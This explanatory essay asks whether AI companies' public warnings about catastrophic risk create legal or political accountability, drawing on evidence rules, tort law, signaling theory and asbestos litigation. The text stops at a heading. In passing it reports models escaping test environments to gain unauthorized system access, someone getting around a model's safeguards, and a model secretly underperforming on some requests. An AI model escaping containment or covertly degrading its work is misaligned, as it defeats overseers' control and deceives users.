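# Do AI Developers' Public Admissions of Catastrophic Risk Create Accountability?

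## What counts as an admission, and how one can bind

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX build the most capable AI systems. Leaders or senior staff at all of them have said publicly that the technology could go badly wrong on a very large scale, and several have said that it could kill everyone. An *admission* is a public statement by a company or its leaders conceding that their own product or activity could cause grave harm. *Accountability* means a consequence that the speaker cannot escape at will: liability, an order from a court or regulator, market losses, or an enforceable duty to act. A chief executive who warns of human extinction and faces only a week of bad press has made an admission but has not yet been held accountable for it.

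Like AI developers, asbestos, tobacco, nuclear and oil companies knew of serious hazards. What happened to them is the best available evidence on whether acknowledging a danger binds anyone.

### What developers have said

In November 2026 four advocacy groups gathered many of the AI industry's remarks into a lawsuit against all five companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. The main items, with some that the plaintiffs' opening pages leave out, are these:

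- 2015: Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That year he also told a conference that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime, a remark that Galef (2015) recorded in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*.
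- May 2023: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Signing cost them little, which affects its value as a signal.
- July 2023 to January 2026: Amodei told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI would go wrong. By September 17, 2025 his figure was 25% for things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the danger of civilization-level damage, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed.
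- April 2025: Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean roughly a system as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They found it plausible that powerful systems would arrive by 2030, expected that AGI could pose a risk of "severe harm", and called their plan a roadmap rather than a solution.
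- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post that Fortune (2026) dates to September 8. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, who wrote that concern rises with seniority.

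Meta's record is weaker and less consistent. Yann LeCun, while its chief AI scientist, dismissed existential risk as "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, conceded in July 2025 that superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) "will raise novel safety concerns", as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he found it surprising that other developers' talk was "so filled with doom", though Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also reports that he wants humanity to keep control so that superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us". On November 22, 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, went further, saying he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained AI self-improvement, as Giella reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026).

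Some companies say very little about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed the public statements of eight developers up to November 2025. It found that Alibaba Cloud and its leaders rarely mentioned the subject. The founder of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, hardly spoke in public at all, though his staff had begun to. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, talked about extinction, but the company's own publications did not mention it. The quiet firms may be no less worried, but they have made fewer statements that anyone can quote.

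Quotation can also make a remark sound more definite than it was. According to the plaintiffs, Google DeepMind wrote that AGI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". In the paper, those words are part of a definition that gives such existential risks as clear examples of severe harm. Shah and colleagues say in the next paragraph that AGI could pose a potential risk of severe harm, without picking a threshold. A reader can fairly combine the two statements, but the plaintiffs made that connection themselves, and a defense lawyer would point that out. Amodei's 25% is similarly imprecise. An interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, but he described the outcome as things going very badly, which could fall well short of extinction.

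### Four kinds of statement

The law has different uses for these remarks, depending on what kind of statement each one is.

The 2023 sentence and Wang's post are general warnings about AI. They describe no particular product or event, so little in them could prove false. Their main legal use is to show that the speaker was aware of a danger.

A probability estimate like Amodei's or Hubinger's puts a number on the risk, and courts do weigh likelihood. But both men were guessing about the future of a whole technology, and neither estimated the chance that Claude, Anthropic's model, would injure anyone. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains, but jurors come from outside, where almost nobody would accept such odds from an airplane or a drug.

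A specific disclosure is a report of a known defect or incident. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Each announcement described something the company's own product had already done. If a model does the same thing again and harms someone, the developer can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

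A speaker who makes a promise about safeguards can break it. After the escapes, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring. Altman also said that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Some sentences only resemble promises. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them. This sets a standard for everyone but doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular step.

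The most frightening statements tend to be the least useful in court. An extinction warning gives a plaintiff less to work with than a routine paragraph about a security incident or a pledge with a deadline.

### Five routes from words to consequences

A statement can come back to the speaker in at least five ways.

1. A plaintiff or regulator can use it as evidence of what the company knew.
2. The statement can itself be the wrong, if it misleads. Securities law turns on materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. It is hard to catch a company this way for calling its product deadly, and easier to catch one that describes safeguards it does not have.
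3. It can become a duty, if the company writes it into a contract or if a legislature obliges developers to follow the safety policies they publish.
4. It can move prices. Investors can mark a company down, and insurers can charge more or refuse cover.
5. It can move politics, when lawmakers take the warning as a reason to regulate.

Prices can restrain a developer only up to a point. As an essay in Noema points out, an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets beyond that. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Anthropic concedes something close to this in its stock-market filing, where it doubts that the whole insurance industry could underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

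Politics is the most visible way an admission can come to bind developers, and the least certain. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more of the industry's engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down. Neither proposal binds developers unless it becomes law.

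### A party's own words as evidence

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, an opposing party's statement is not hearsay. The rule covers what the party itself said, adopted as true, or authorized someone to say. It also covers what its coconspirators said to further the conspiracy, and what its agent or employee said "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed".

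The employee clause matters most here because a corporation can speak only through people. Many older decisions excluded an employee's statements unless the employer had authorized that person to speak for it. vLex's *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the textbook example of a company truck driver who hits a car and apologizes for having been drinking. The apology is inadmissible against the company under the older view but admissible under the federal rule.

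Whether that clause covers a statement in the inventory has little to do with how alarming the speaker was. Amodei's estimates are admissible against Anthropic because he was its chief executive talking about its business. Hubinger's post probably is too, because he was writing about alignment while leading alignment work there. Marks prefaced his thread by saying that he wrote in a personal capacity, but the clause depends on subject and timing, so the preface may not help Anthropic much. Coxon's post is a harder case. If his employment had already ended when he posted, the clause does not cover it, although Hubinger's reply that he was "correct" might make part of it admissible, and Coxon could in any case testify. Altman's 2015 remarks predate OpenAI, so they are not statements by its employee. A plaintiff could still use them against Altman personally, or offer them only to show which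 dangers he had in mind, which the hearsay rule does not forbid.

State courts have their own rules, which matters because much AI litigation is in California. Section 1222 of California's Evidence Code still requires the company to have authorized the speaker to speak for it. A plaintiff in California state court can therefore rely much more safely on a chief executive's warning than on a researcher's.

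Teaching notes from Indiana University explain that a party cannot use the rule to offer its own statements. Anthropic therefore could not rely on it to put Amodei's warnings before a jury on the company's behalf. A statement that is admitted is also not conclusive, and the company may explain or contradict it to the jury.

### From negligence to recklessness

What an admission can prove depends on how blameworthy the plaintiff says the company was. Negligence is the lowest rung: a failure to take reasonable care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law that Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* quotes, names three primary factors: how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the precautions were. Lawyers often compress these into an inequality. A company should take a precaution when

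B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard removes a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an accident that would kill a million people. P × L is then 100 expected deaths, and a court could expect a company to spend heavily to avoid them. With losses that large, even a small probability from a chief executive is worth having if you are the plaintiff. It also weakens a common defense, that nobody can predict what an AI model will do.

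Recklessness requires that the developer actually knew of the danger, while negligence requires only that it should have known. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp gives the Restatement's definition of recklessness as conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm, and complains that courts have never applied it consistently. An admission is strong evidence that the developer was conscious of the risk. It is much weaker evidence of disregard, since a developer that spends heavily on safety can point to that spending in its defense.

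Recklessness matters because it can lead to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. California's test for them is demanding. One ground is malice, which under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294* includes despicable conduct "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". The court notes in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a model jury instruction, treat despicable conduct as a requirement in addition to conscious disregard. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must also have had the guilty knowledge. Amodei plainly qualifies, but a research lead like Hubinger might not. Paul Christiano, a director of OpenAI since September 2026, wrote the week he joined the board that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment.

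A further gap for catastrophic risk is that no precedent exists for calculating punitive damages from harms that could have happened but did not, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes. For now, if an accident injured one person but could have killed thousands, the damages would reflect only the one injury.

### Why admitting a risk is not a wrong

A negligence claim requires an injury, a careless act and a causal link between them, and a developer's statement that AI could cause extinction does not establish any of these. Makers of cars and medicines also know that their products will kill some people, but they can legally sell them if they take reasonable care and give adequate warnings. Companies more often get into legal trouble for staying silent, since a maker that hides a known danger can be liable for failure to warn.

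There is also a policy reason not to punish candor. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society depends heavily on them to find those risks. If every warning helps the next plaintiff, a cautious general counsel will advise the company to look less closely and write less down. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers, but concludes that it is not enough without regulation that applies before harm occurs.

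Some claims can be brought before a disaster happens. A court can order a defendant to stop a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The Unfair Competition Law also allows injunctions, which is why the plaintiffs of November 2026 chose it. Even under that law, the warning is only evidence, and the plaintiffs still have to show that the conduct behind it is unlawful, unfair or deceptive.

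### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case, from asbestos to the AI lawsuits.

1. Did anyone use the acknowledgement against the speaker? A plaintiff who quotes it in a complaint is enough for a yes.
2. Did it change the outcome? This is harder, because the plaintiff might have won or lost without it. The best evidence is a judge, jury or regulator who relied on the statement in reaching a decision.
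3. Did it cost the speaker anything? Damages and fines count, and so do a lower share price, dearer insurance or lost freedom to act.
4. Did conduct change? A company may change course for reasons of its own, so timing alone proves little.

A yes to the fourth question does not by itself establish accountability. OpenAI did change its conduct by pausing some evaluations after its models escaped, but it chose the pause itself and could choose when to end it. According to Nolan, it also told reporters that on August 28, 2026 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

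## The 2023 extinction statement and the theory of signals

The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, 2023, is still the AI industry's best-known admission of catastrophic risk. Economists have shown that whether a listener should learn anything from such a message depends on what the sender would lose by sending it and what the sender wants the listener to do.

### How the statement came about

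David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to CNN (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the organizers first showed it to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. It then reached the major labs, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by the day it came out.

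Besides Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the list includes OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer at the time, Microsoft's chief technology officer, two co-founders of Google DeepMind and two co-founders of xAI. The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Bill Gates also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader from Meta had signed.

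The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The brevity also let people sign even if they disagreed about which dangers mattered or what to do about them. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. On the statement's page, the center said one aim was to create "common knowledge", meaning that each worried expert would know that the others were worried too, and would know that they knew it. That probably made it easier for everyone to speak.

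But the signers didn't commit to doing anything. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* observed that they had not specified what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but few of them were from the leading labs. The executives passed over that letter and signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. They may have had honest reasons, such as thinking a pause unworkable, but the contrast suggests that they gave up little by signing in May.

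Altman had gone further than the statement. That month he told a Senate subcommittee that advanced AI warranted government intervention, and he supported licenses for developers of the most capable models. He also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, then withdrew the threat. Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, explains that the difficult requirements concerned data privacy and copyrighted training material. Altman could consistently object to those and still want rules against extinction, but he resisted the regulation that was closest to burdening him.

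### What makes a signal costly

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market is the standard account of how an action can reveal something that words cannot. Employers can't observe ability directly, but a degree can reveal it if studying is harder for weaker students. In general, a signal separates sincere senders from insincere ones when

cost to the sincere sender < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere sender.

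Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth $500 million to an AI developer, and that delaying a new model by three months would lose any developer $700 million in sales. A cautious developer thinks the model could cause an accident and expects the delay to save it $400 million. The delay's net cost is therefore $300 million, which is less than the reputation is worth, so the developer delays. A reckless developer expects no such saving and would lose $700 million to gain $500 million, so it releases the model at once. An outsider who sees a delay can therefore infer that the developer is cautious.

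To be informative, a signal must cost the two developers different amounts. If delaying cost each of them $300 million, both would delay and the outsider would learn nothing. Signing a sentence is a weaker signal than delaying. If it cost either developer $1 million in staff time and awkward interviews, both would sign, and an outsider who thought half of all developers were cautious would still think so. Even if one in five reckless developers refused to sign, a signature would raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the signer was cautious only from 50% to about 56%.

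CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in October 2023. Its definition of a costly signal focuses on what happens later: the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. It lists four kinds:

- tying hands, which means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break;
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, for example by building testing facilities;
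- installment costs, which fall due over time, such as continuing verification;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can later recover.

The extinction statement fits none of them, because it contains no commitment that a signer could back down from. A safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond, comes closer to tying hands, although developers can revise their own frameworks. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term *fakeability* for how easy or hard it is to send a signal without performing the action that goes with it, and no action goes with signing the statement.

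### What cheap talk can convey

A message is *cheap talk* if sending it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. It can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much information it can carry.

In the standard example, a sender knows how dangerous a technology is. Call the danger θ, a number equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A receiver, say a legislature, does not know θ and chooses how strongly to respond, a number *a*. Their losses are

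receiver: (a − θ)²  sender: (a − θ − b)².

The receiver wants a response that matches the danger exactly, while the sender wants one stronger by *b*, the bias. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* compares the sender to a financial adviser who always wants the client to invest somewhat more than is best for the client.

The sender can't credibly report θ exactly, because a receiver who believed exact reports would give the sender a reason to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender instead divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval θ is in. The receiver then responds with the interval's midpoint. A sender whose θ falls on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so the sender's ideal response, θ + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

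The lengths also have to add up to 1, so *N* messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. With a bias of 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cut-points near 0.13 and 0.47. With a bias of 0.25, the left-hand side is already 1 for two messages, so two messages are not possible. At that bias or any larger one, the sender conveys nothing and the receiver does best to ignore the message.

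If the sender wants a weaker response than the receiver does, the picture flips:

| Message | True danger if the sender wants a stronger response (bias 0.05) | True danger if the sender wants a weaker response (bias 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 0.53 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 |

A warning from someone who benefits from raising alarm is consistent with more than half the range of possible danger levels. If the speaker would rather avoid a reaction, the same warning narrows the danger to the top 13% of that range. Lawyers have a similar intuition about statements against interest.

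In the model, the listener knows the sender's bias, but people listening to AI developers do not know theirs. A chief executive may also want to impress investors, win lenient treatment from regulators and recruit researchers, and a single warning reaches all three groups.

### Facts that a listener can check

The theory gives more reason for optimism when the speaker can prove what it says. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers tend to disclose verifiable facts voluntarily, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

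Suppose five developers have each measured how often their models escape a test environment, and the rates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per thousand runs. Each can prove its figure, and everyone knows that it has one. If all of them keep quiet, the public assumes each has the average rate, 3. The developers with rates of 1 and 2 therefore gain by publishing. The average among the silent is now 4, so the developer with a rate of 3 publishes too. The average rises to 4.5, and the developer with a rate of 4 follows. Only the developer with a rate of 5 stays silent, and the public can infer from its silence that it has the worst rate.

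A probability of doom doesn't fit this model. Amodei has no document that could prove his estimate is really 25%. There are no past human extinctions to compare it with, and humanity's survival would be consistent with both 25% and 1%. So a listener can't conclude much from silence either. The founder of DeepSeek may rarely speak in public because he is unworried, because he is very worried, or because he dislikes interviews.

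The argument also assumes that disclosure has almost no downside for the developer. If published figures can be used in a lawsuit, a developer with a good record may stay silent along with those with bad records, so silence no longer clearly indicates a bad one. Test results, incident logs and outside inspections are still far better evidence than forecasts because others can check them.

### Are the warnings advertising?

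Critics made this charge before the statement appeared. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, wrote in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) also reports that the writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. He noted that Facebook had asked for regulation and then got to take part when legislators wrote the rules. Kahn describes other critics who thought the talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms such as biased systems and the use of people's work without consent.

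More recent versions of the charge don't require anyone to be lying. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He objects that the risk becomes the reason to build the technology, on the grounds that worse people will develop it if conscientious people do not. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be true and still be an advertisement, because investors who pay for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is powerful, and a technology that could cause extinction can surely do routine office work.

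Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He also says the leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who isn't worried, and he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

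This is strong evidence against a conspiracy, but it doesn't rebut Seymour or Serazio, who accept that the speakers are sincere. They are arguing about what the cheap-talk model calls bias, since a sincere speaker can still have a stake in how listeners react. Alexander's point about outsiders is the most useful to a listener. Academics have much less to gain from an AI company's valuation than its executives do, so the survey is better evidence about the danger than any number of executives' signatures.

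People who left the companies also sent stronger signals than the people running them. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Someone who privately dismissed the danger would have had little reason to risk that money.

Serazio's own research fits poorly with the marketing theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, they would probably appear in the commercials. They may work better on investors and recruits, whom companies do not reach through commercials, than on ordinary customers.

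Warnings also create risks for the developers who issue them, because they give plaintiffs evidence and legislators a reason to act. Students picketed Altman's talk at University College London in May 2023 and used his remark that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". By April 2026, public hostility had become more dangerous. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) reported a Molotov cocktail attack. Executives' warnings should not be blamed for the attack, since people have many grievances against AI, but Anthropic's stock-market filing does list public backlash as a business risk. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes AI founders who seem baffled that the public believed their warnings.

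If they really were baffled, we can infer little from those costs about what they believed in 2023. A cost makes a signal informative only if the sender expected it and if it is higher for insincere senders than for sincere ones. A lawsuit or a picket line hurts sincere and insincere executives about equally. On balance, the warnings are reasonable evidence that many people inside the companies are afraid, but poor evidence of how likely the catastrophe is or how any company will behave.

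### Claude Mythos Preview

Acts that give up revenue should be more informative. Two candidates are OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, which it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model was too good at attacking computer systems, and instead gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their software first.

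Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After using the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of input and $125 per million of output. LLM Stats, a site that tracks models, reports that Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to restrict access. If so, Anthropic chose to bear a cost that its rules did not impose.

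The cost was probably smaller than it looked. Anthropic valued the credits at its own price of $125 per million output tokens, at which $100 million buys 800 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $40 per million for the current successor, which would make the same quantity worth $32 million. The launch partners were also among the most desirable customers for a software company. And if Anthropic was short of computing power, as the whole industry was, it could not have sold the model to everyone anyway.

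The restriction also benefited Anthropic. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see it as part of a longer effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the model may have been better at exploiting security flaws, that the cautious rollout was justified, and that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the danger. But it argues that their safety decisions have repeatedly helped the business by attracting talented researchers and justifying closer control over customers.

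Its best example came on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos share the same underlying model, and that Fable's safeguards send riskier requests to a weaker one. Anthropic announced at the same time that Fable would perform worse, without telling the user, on requests to help build competing frontier models. It justified this on safety grounds, saying other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. The policy would also have hampered its rivals. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy, and Fable now openly passes such requests to the weaker model.

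So the restriction meets Spence's condition only if a reckless developer's losses from it would have exceeded the gain in reputation, and nobody outside Anthropic knows either figure. Waiting two months is consistent with caution, since it gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to build safeguards, but a cynical company might have done the same as marketing. Competition did make holding back riskier. Nolan's newsletter of April 16 already noted that OpenAI had introduced its own highly capable cybersecurity model. The restriction is better evidence of caution than a signature is, but like OpenAI's pause it was voluntary, so it wasn't accountability. In CSET's terms, much of the cost was also reducible.

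The government did impose a restriction that Anthropic could not lift at will. In mid-June it ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It disputed the reasoning, arguing that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities, but its own public warnings about the unrestricted model made the government's concern hard to dismiss as absurd. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later, after talks that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said were meant to ensure "alignment" with American interests.

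### Do audiences change their minds?

The press release for the 2023 statement mentioned a recent poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future. That poll came before the statement, so the signers were joining an existing majority. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarizes earlier work by Neri and Cozman, which argued that experts' public statements can amplify awareness of existential risk. But people can be aware of a risk without making it a priority, and the same review reports that most people worry more about tangible problems such as losing their jobs.

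A more direct test is to question people before and after they hear the case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, asking how large the risk seemed, how confident people were and how high a priority it should be. This design suits the question of whether arguments persuade, but is less suited to measuring the effect of a bare warning, because the audience had chosen to come and heard the reasoning at length. An experiment on the statement itself would give one group the sentence with the executives' names, another the same sentence with academics' names and a third no sentence. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people discount a warning from someone with a product to sell.

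Evidence of the statement's effect on policymakers is mostly anecdotal, and timing makes it hard to interpret. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already met President Biden to discuss regulation before they signed. Representative Lieu of the AI Kill Switch Act also signed the statement, so he did not need it to persuade him. The order against Fable 5 is a clearer case of officials reacting quickly. According to Anthropic, the order was prompted by a report that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, a claim government engineers could test themselves.

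## Asbestos: how known hazards became a duty to warn

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that do not burn. Companies have sold it as insulation since at least the 1870s, and shipyards, refineries and builders used it heavily for most of the twentieth century. People who breathe the fibers can develop asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes around the lungs and abdomen. Both diseases usually take more than ten years to appear. Unlike AI executives, who now speak publicly about the risks of their products, the companies that sold asbestos learned of a deadly hazard and kept quiet about it. Courts eventually ordered them to pay damages for failing to warn people.

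### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff says that a product caused an injury because the maker did not tell users about a danger. Many of the rules come from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the 1960s edition of the case-law summary that courts also consult on negligence. The plaintiff has to show five things:

1. The maker owed the plaintiff a warning. A company in the business of selling a product owes one to everyone who will use it, including people who got it from somebody else. Some products, such as certain drugs, are worth selling even though nobody can make them safe, but the seller must still disclose the danger.
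2. The maker knew of the danger when it sold the product, or should have known.
3. It gave no adequate warning. An adequate one is likely to reach the user and conveys how serious the danger is.
4. A proper warning would have led the plaintiff to avoid the danger.
5. The plaintiff suffered an injury.

Lawyers usually call this strict liability, but the term is misleading for warnings because in most states the maker is liable only for dangers it could have foreseen. A user who carelessly fails to notice a danger can still recover damages, but one who knows about it and unreasonably goes ahead cannot. A clear warning therefore also protects the company that gives it, as cigarette makers later found.

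A risk can be very small and still require a warning. In an earlier case, *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a polio vaccine gave the disease to about one person in a million. The maker argued that this was too rare to mention. The court disagreed because people should be able to decide for themselves whether to accept a risk of death or major disability.

### Clarence Borel's case

Clarence Borel worked as an industrial insulator from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but the men on the job told each other it dissolved when it hit the lungs. Employers supplied no respirators in his early years, and he found he couldn't breathe through the later ones. Doctors diagnosed asbestosis in 1969 and found mesothelioma when they removed his right lung in 1970. He died before the trial, and his widow took over his suit. In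 *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld her victory against six manufacturers.

The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators until about 1968. They relied on a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men in that survey had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short a time for the disease to show. A 1965 study by Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 insulators and found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience. Even one of the companies' own expert witnesses agreed that the danger of asbestosis had been common knowledge in the 1930s.

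The court held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". Each therefore had to keep up with the research and was presumed to know it. Each also had to test its own product, and to test more when the danger was greater. None of the six had ever tested how its insulation affected the men who installed it. The court's rule partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages AI developers from investigating risks. If a court applies the *Borel* rule, a developer that avoids looking is still responsible for whatever a competent search would have found.

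Three of the companies pointed out that they had put warnings on their packages, Johns-Manville in 1964 and the other two in 1966. By then Borel's illness was irreversible. On the labels, the companies warned that inhaling asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods "may be harmful" and told users to avoid breathing the dust, but they did not mention death or cancer. The court called the advice to avoid the dust "black humor", since insulation workers had no way to follow it.

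AI executives' warnings have the opposite problem. The 2023 extinction statement conveys how serious the risk is but names no product, so it would be poor evidence that a developer had adequately warned users of a particular model.

On causation, Borel had testified before his death that if he had known how dangerous the dust was, "I would have gotten out of it." It was harder to show which companies were responsible. He had used many companies' products over 33 years, and no doctor could say which dust had made him ill, so every defendant could have blamed the others. The court reasoned that the damage was cumulative, so a jury could find that each company had caused some of it. Because nobody could divide the injury, each was liable for all of it.

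The jury set damages at $79,436.24, of which earlier settlements covered about a quarter. It also found that Borel had been careless, so his widow won under strict liability, where ordinary carelessness by the user is no defense. It did not find any of the companies grossly negligent.

Published medical literature was enough to establish asbestos makers' duty to warn, without a confession. States have since disagreed about whether manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that even experts could not have discovered a danger at the time. New Jersey's highest court refused in 1982 to let asbestos makers raise that defense, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983). A paper from the New Jersey Courts says that people came to see the decision as going too far. California's highest court allowed the defense in 1991, the Los Angeles Times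 (1991) reported. An AI executive's public warnings would therefore matter most in a state like California, where they could weaken that defense.

### The Sumner Simpson letters

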